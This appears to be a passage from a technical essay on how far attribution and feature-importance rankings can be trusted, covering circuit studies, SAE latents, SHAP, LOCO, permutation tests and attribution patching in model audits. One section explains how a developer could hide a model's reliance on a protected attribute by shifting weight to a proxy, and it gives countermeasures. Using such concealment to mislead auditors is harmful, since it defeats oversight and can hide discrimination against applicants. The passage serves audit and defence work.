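The ranking can still differ greatly between individual prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models on six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. They selected the top 10% of units for each prompt and measured what share of these were also in the top 10% for at least half of all prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for large components (attention heads and MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) but only 3.9% for single neurons. With RelP, another gradient-based method,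 the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, the average share was 17.3%, ranging from a few per cent on science questions to 41% on addition.

With enough prompts, the average scores of neurons or latents may still have a clear order, and the intervals would be narrow. But the list could omit most of the neurons that matter for a particular prompt, because the order describes the average over prompts.

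### Why more prompts from one template are not enough

Suppose that latent A outscores latent B by 1 point on average across all wordings of a task. The gap has a standard deviation of 3 between templates and 10 between prompts from the same template. An auditor happens to choose a template in which B outscores A by 2. With 100 prompts from this template, a typical 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −4 to 0. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from about −2.2 to −1.8. The auditor can now be almost certain that B ranks above A on this template, even though A ranks above B for the task as a whole.

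An auditor who uses a single template cannot tell from the data how the results would differ with other wordings. Using 100 templates with one prompt each, instead of 100 prompts from one template, raises the standard error only from 1.00 to 1.04. The interval then applies to the whole range of wordings from which the auditor drew the templates. If each template supplies several prompts, the tests must account for clustering by template.

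Two studies found seemingly contradictory results on how much wording matters. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, whereas Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates for the verb task in GPT-2 small. But Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, and they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting connections, while Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt. If every paraphrased dataset contained a similar mix of wordings, the averages could agree even though each wording used different connections.

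Wu and colleagues found the same dependence on templates in small models trained on computer code. One of their two tasks was choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. The average overlap between circuits for prompts from different templates was 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task. Two random lists of the same length would overlap by about 0.03, so the circuits had a part in common. Some of the difference between circuits may come from the individual prompts rather than the templates.

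One of their examples shows how a finding can fail when applied to a new wording. On one prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. They then let only the connections in that prompt's own circuit respond to it, holding all the others at their values from the corrupted prompt, and the lead fell to 0.07. When they used the circuit from a differently worded prompt, the lead became −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong form. This is a single pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration, and does not show how often such reversals happen.

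### Choices of method are not random draws

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven settings of the scoring procedure for the year task in the instruction-trained Llama model. The most typical circuit had 28 connections and came from replacing a connection's activity with an average value, a common baseline. Using the activity from the corrupted prompt instead gave 16 connections, all of them among the 28. When they also aggregated the scores by median instead of sum, they got ten connections, only three of them among the 28. The three circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors on 19% or 20% of prompts, so performance is no reason to prefer one of them.

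A median and a sum measure different things. If a connection matters greatly on a few prompts and not at all on the rest, its median score is zero but its sum may be large. Rankings by median and by sum can therefore both be correct and still differ, even with more data.

The corruption can have a random part and a chosen part. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. If the exact noise differs from row to row, the intervals include its effect. The strength is chosen, and the choice may matter because large and small disturbances may act through different connections. The selected circuits did change with the strength, and their overlap varied most at about 0.2.

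Changing the method can matter more than changing the task. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for large components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 at the component level.

If an auditor treated each version of the method as a row and built intervals from those rows, the intervals would have no clear meaning, because the versions are not a random sample from any population of methods. Four of the seven versions that Méloux and colleagues compared are variants of EAP-IG with the same type of gradient path, so pooling all seven would give that approach more than half the weight only because the researchers tried more variants of it. The scores may also be in different units, in which case the auditor would have to rescale them, and the choice of scale would affect the ranking.

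It is better to build a separate set of intervals for each reasonable choice and report them side by side. Some features may rank high under every choice. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together for GPT-2 small on the year task, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and a few appeared in more than 80% of them.

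If the auditor named a feature in advance, the claim that it is in the top k under every method needs no extra correction. As with a claim to first place, every test has to succeed, so adding methods cannot make a false claim more likely. If the auditor picks features after seeing the results, the 5% error rate has to be split across the methods, so with four methods each set of intervals needs a confidence level of 98.75%.

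A lender who wants to show that a protected attribute is not a leading factor should choose the methods before seeing any rankings and report all of them. Otherwise the lender could try several baselines and publish only the one that ranks the attribute lowest, and the intervals for that ranking would not reflect the search.

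## Does a certified high rank show that the model relies on the feature?

With enough observations, rank intervals narrow to the true ranks, but each attribution method defines a true score differently. If the method doesn't measure what the auditor needs to know, more data makes the auditor more certain of the ranks without making them more relevant to the audit.

Correlated inputs show how this can happen. Suppose a model computes

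$$f=x_1+x_2+1.5\,x_3$$

All three inputs are standard normal. x₃ is independent of the others, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal, as if the same income figure were stored in two columns. SHAP programs often use a marginal baseline, which means they fill in missing inputs with values drawn from the data without regard to the known inputs. As in Lundberg and Lee's linear case, each SHAP value is then the input's weight times its difference from its mean. The mean absolute SHAP values are √(2/π), or about 0.80, for each of x₁ and x₂, and about 1.20 for x₃.

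With enough observations, the intervals are [1, 1] for x₃ and [2, 3] for the other two. These intervals are correct, but the income figure changes the prediction by 1.60 on average, more than x₃ does. It ranks lower only because the model reads it from two columns.

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, the developer could also have split the weight between them differently:

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Most important |
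|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 | x₃ |
| 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ | 1.60 | 0 | 1.20 | x₁ |
| 5x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5x₃ | 3.99 | 2.39 | 1.20 | x₁, with x₃ last |

The three models make the same prediction for every applicant, yet with enough data the intervals would certify three different rankings. Each ranking describes its formula correctly, but none shows how much the decisions depend on income.

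### Marginal, conditional and refitted scores

Permutation importance is also a marginal measure, because it shuffles one column without regard to the others. A conditional measure redraws the feature's value from those that are plausible given the other features. A third approach, called LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), trains a new model without the feature and measures how much accuracy drops. Goldwasser and Hooker say their rank tests work with all three, but a verified rank holds only for the definition of importance that the auditor chose.

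For the first model, if the outcome equals f and the loss is the squared error, the three definitions give these scores:

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (shuffle the column) | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Conditional (redraw given the others) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Refitting (train without it) | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 |

The marginal score measures how strongly the model responds when one column changes by itself. The conditional score measures how much the model gains from information that only this column supplies. The refitted score is the accuracy a developer would lose by deleting the column.

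A lender could therefore truthfully report a refitted score of zero for a protected attribute that the model uses heavily, provided that another column carries the same information. The score supports the claim that the lender could drop the attribute and refit the model without making its predictions worse, but not the claim that the current model does not use the attribute.

The copies do not have to be perfect for this to happen. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that in a linear model the refitted score is

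$$\psi_j=\beta_j^2\;\mathbb E\bigl[(X_j-\mathbb E[X_j\mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr]$$

where β_j is the feature's weight and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the others cannot predict. If x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, this part would be 1 − 0.9², so the score of x₁ would be 0.19 instead of the 1 that it would have if the inputs were independent.

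Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Verdinelli and Wasserman call it correlation distortion because it may lead users to conclude that an influential feature is irrelevant. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether a measure should ignore correlation depends on what importance is meant to capture. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how refitted scores shrink as inputs become more correlated while permutation scores do not, but does not argue for either position. In an audit, the claim should determine which measure to use, so the auditor needs to write down the claim first.

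Shapley values do not remove the difficulty. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider Shapley values that compare models refitted on different groups of features. These values divide credit equally among identical features, whatever their weights. An influential feature with nine copies gets only a tenth of the credit they share, and a feature that has no effect on the outcome gets as much credit as its influential copy. SHAP with a conditional baseline splits credit in the same way. For the model 2x₁ + 1.5x₃, it gives x₁ and x₂ a mean absolute value of 0.80 each, although the model does not use x₂.

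*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) proposes a measure that removes the effect of correlation. It is the value that LOCO would take if the feature were independent of all the others and the outcome still depended on the features in the same way. If two inputs are perfect copies, the data contain no information about this value, and its confidence interval would be infinitely long, so the auditor would at least see that the data can't answer the question. Correlation changes the true value of refitted scores and Shapley values, so their intervals can stay narrow and the auditor gets no warning.

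Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction "a Faustian bargain" because the decorrelated measure depends on the outcome at combinations of features that rarely or never occur, where any estimate is unreliable. They recommend a version of LOCO that divides by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This reduces the distortion but doesn't always eliminate it.

### Combinations that never occur

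Permutation importance has the same weakness. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

In a simulation with ten inputs, five had a weight of 1. When all inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked all ten in the correct order. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2, while linear models kept the correct order.

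A simpler simulation explains the error. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shuffling x₂ produces pairs such as a high x₁ with a low x₂, far from any training data. For these pairs, each tree in the forest predicts an average from one end of the data or the other, so shuffling x₂ can change the prediction greatly and make x₂ appear important. The score is right in the sense that the forest does respond to x₂ at those points, but no real case lies there. Rank intervals computed from these scores would still certify x₂ as important.

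The choice of definition also matters with real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its column and low when they also retrained the model on the shuffled data, presumably because other inputs carry much of the same information.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also rejects unrestricted shuffling and proposes conditional alternatives. One of its co-authors, Cynthia Rudin, had helped define the ratio form of permutation importance in 2018. The alternatives keep the artificial records realistic, but they measure conditional importance instead of marginal importance.

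### Ranking groups of features

An auditor can avoid much of this by ranking groups of correlated features. In the example, the pair x₁ and x₂ outranks x₃ under all three definitions. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. They also point out that the joint importance can't be calculated from the single-feature scores.

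To build the group, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, recalculating the LOCO score and repeating. In the example, the score is 0 for x₁ alone and 4 for x₁ and x₂ together. Such a jump shows that the single feature scored low because another feature could substitute for it.

To compute rank intervals for groups of features, the auditor needs to change only the columns being ranked. For a model that adds up the effects of its inputs, the auditor adds the signed SHAP values of a group's members in each row, takes the absolute value and treats the result as a single column. The group of x₁ and x₂ then scores 1.60 in all three versions of the model. Adding the absolute values instead would give 6.38 for the third version, because that version has two large effects that mostly cancel.

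The auditor should fix the groups before seeing any scores, using the meaning of the inputs or the correlations between them. Large groups tend to score higher than small ones, so a developer who could choose the groups afterwards could influence the ranking.

SAE latents raise the same problem, because a dictionary may split one concept among several latents. Suppose a concept has a total attribution of 10, divided equally among five latents. Each scores 2, so all five rank below an unrelated latent that scores 3. An audit that reports single latents could miss the most important concept, however many prompts it uses. Attributions that multiply a slope by a distance can be added across latents, so the auditor can score a group without running the model again, but it is hard to decide which latents belong together.

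### Gradient scores and direct interventions

When the features are internal units, auditors usually want to know what would happen if they changed one. Activation patching measures this directly by replacing the unit's activity with its activity from a matched prompt. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. If δ is the change in the component's activity, the true effect on the output is

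$$\Delta=\underbrace{g\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution}}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where g is the slope of the output and H describes how that slope changes as the activity changes. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the way later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, which was 2 to 66 times as large.

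One of their examples is an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words. The task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and they averaged the scores over 50 prompts. Direct patching gave the head an effect of 0.765 and placed it seventh out of 144. Attribution estimated the effect at 0.174 and placed the head 27th. With more prompts, an interval built from the attributions would narrow to about 27th place, and the auditor would conclude with high confidence that the head was outside the top 20.

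Agreement across the whole ranking varied between models and tasks. Zhang and Wang measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Values ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M, where the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, to 0.72 in Gemma 2 2B, where they agreed on about 86%.

The top of the ranking can be more accurate than these figures suggest. Attribution found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects on the name task in GPT-2, but only 49% on a task about ranges of years. The results for SAE latents are better still. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2, and the correlation between attribution and direct patching was above 0.999 at both. A few large effects can dominate such a correlation, so it does not guarantee that latents near a cut are in the right order,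 but it is strong evidence that attribution closely approximated most of the effects large enough to matter. A single latent usually changes the activations less than a whole attention head does, so a straight-line approximation tends to be more accurate for latents.

Auditors can also find many of the unreliable scores without patching every component. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term in the formula by the size of the attribution, and suggest treating a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. The misranked head had a ratio of 1.32. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose attribution was off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, most of them unnecessarily.

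Adding the second term to the estimate moved the head from 27th to 12th place. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. The correction does not always help. On factual questions in Gemma 2 9B, the average error for the five most important heads fell only from 61% to 57% of the range of true effects. On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting it into five smaller steps lowered it to 18%.

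### Why activity does not reveal influence

Many researchers rank latents without gradients. They look for latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, or they fit a probe, a simple regression that predicts the output from a latent's activity. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that such evidence generally cannot show what an intervention would do.

Their smallest example resembles the duplicated income column. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone does not affect the output. The same observations would fit a model that depends only on the first coordinate, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two models.

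By the general theorem, ordinary prompts show only how the output responds to the kinds of variation that occur in those prompts. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction outside that variation, the observed activity and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This was usually the case in the experiments. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 similar prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the variation within a group. More data of the same kind would narrow the rank intervals of a correlation score but would not determine the intervention's effect. Gradients can provide the missing information because they are calculated from the model's computation, not just from its outputs on the observed prompts.

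Guo and colleagues then switched off single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Among the cases with any effect, gradients were right in 91% to 97%, depending on the model, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance largely because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there. The result shows that these probes missed many effects, not that they usually predicted the wrong direction.

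For example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues had ranked latents with FDFI, a method based on *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), whose approach handled correlated features better than LOCO or Shapley values in the paper's own simulations. Switching off the latent that FDFI ranked first raised the probability to 0.353, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradients predicted both changes closely. The researchers chose this case after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration rather than a test.

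Their comparison on new prompts, mentioned earlier, is broader evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they chose up to ten latents by attribution and switched them off together on prompts not used to choose them. The average effect was larger than for latents chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weight in all 28. It was larger than for latents chosen by FDFI in 23, but that difference could have been due to the choice of tasks. Attribution is itself a prediction of this effect, so the experiment shows that the prediction also holds on new prompts and when whole latents are removed.

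Attribution became less accurate as the interventions grew. For small steering steps, it identified the candidate latent with the largest response in all 28 combinations, while a random choice would succeed in about three. It succeeded in 16 combinations when the step equalled a latent's maximum activity, and in five when the step was five times that size. A high attribution rank is therefore good evidence about the effects of small changes, but the evidence weakens as the changes get larger.

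### Models built to mislead attribution methods

So far the errors have been accidental, but a developer may want to hide a model's reliance on a feature. Shuffled columns and marginal baselines test the model on artificial records, and gradients measure its response to changes that may never occur in real data. A developer can therefore change the scores by altering the model's behaviour outside the real data, without changing its decisions on real cases.

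The simplest way to change a feature's rank without changing the model's decisions is to move weight between duplicate inputs. If x₁ is a protected attribute and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a developer can replace x₁ + x₂ with 2x₂. The attribute's SHAP value falls to zero, but every applicant gets the same decision as before. Rank intervals don't protect against this, because their guarantee covers only the ranks of the SHAP values and also holds for the altered model.

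Lin, Covert and Lee note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that researchers have found attributions sensitive to changes in the input and the model, and have proposed more robust methods. Most of that work concerned gradients, and they extend it to methods that remove features, as SHAP does. Robustness to small changes is useful, but an auditor who suspects concealment also needs other evidence. Ranking a protected attribute together with its close proxies defeats the simplest form of concealment. The auditor can also compare decisions for real applicants who differ in the attribute, which requires no artificial records.

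### Impossibility results and the replies to them

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for neural networks and other flexible models, complete and linear attribution methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use the scores to infer how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

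A model whose only input is income shows why. If an applicant's predicted score is 130 and the average is 100, completeness requires income's attribution to be 30. It is 30 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the prediction, so the applicant cannot learn from the attribution what to change.

This matters when lenders use importance scores to choose the main reasons they give for a rejection. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues show that this practice can harm the consumers the disclosure rules are meant to help. Certifying the top-ranked feature would make the list more stable but no more useful to those consumers.

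The theorem shows that the methods can fail, but not that they fail for every model. An auditor can avoid the problem by defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, to learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, the auditor can enter a higher income and read the new prediction.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different theorem, which they checked by computer. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it orders every pair. (SHAP's completeness is a separate property, about sums of scores.) This is because training can produce two equally good models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so if it orders the pair, it is unfaithful to one of the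 models.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. Their conclusion holds for claims about a training procedure, but a ranking for one deployed model can be both faithful and complete. For claims about the procedure, they propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Rank intervals computed with models as rows serve much the same purpose.

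*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that every method of this type depends on assumptions, for example about the baseline or how the method perturbs inputs, and that researchers should publish those assumptions with the ranking. Showing that two methods agree is not a substitute for publishing them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms push methods towards similar attributions, so agreement between methods that share these axioms is weak evidence that either is right.

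### Ranking the effects of interventions

An audit that makes claims about reliance can use attribution to choose candidates and then intervene on them, as OpenAI did in its steering test. The auditor can compute rank intervals for the interventions too. For each new prompt, the auditor switches off one candidate at a time and records the change in the output. Each prompt is a row, each candidate is a column, and the paired tests and Holm's correction work as before. A certified first place now means that switching off this latent changes the output more, on average, than switching off any other candidate.

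With 20 candidates and 400 new prompts, this takes 8,000 runs with one latent switched off and 400 with none switched off. There are 380 one-sided tests, and the first critical value is about 3.65, so two candidates can be separated at that value only if their average effects differ by at least about 0.18 standard deviations of their row-by-row difference. Testing all 2 million latents in a large dictionary on the same prompts would take 800 million runs, so the auditor still needs attribution for screening.

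The new prompts do not correct errors in the screening, so a component like the misranked head in GPT-2 may never become a candidate. To look for such components, the auditor can patch those that Zhang and Wang's ratio flags and test a random sample of the discarded ones. If none of 300 randomly chosen discarded latents has an effect as large as the weakest candidate's, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded latents do, though in a dictionary of 2 million that could still be up to about 20,000 latents.

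The intervention should match the claim being tested. Switching a latent off tests whether the model's current output depends on it, while steering with a large multiple tests what the latent could do. For a lending model, the auditor can change an attribute in real applications, along with any inputs that would normally change with it, and run the model again. Changing the attribute alone creates the same kind of impossible records as shuffling.

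Single interventions can also miss features that act as substitutes. Suppose two latents are always equally active and the output depends on whichever is stronger. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the other is just as active. Both would therefore rank at the bottom with certainty, even though switching off both together removes the whole effect. An auditor who suspects such substitutes should also switch off groups of related latents and give each group its own column in the table.
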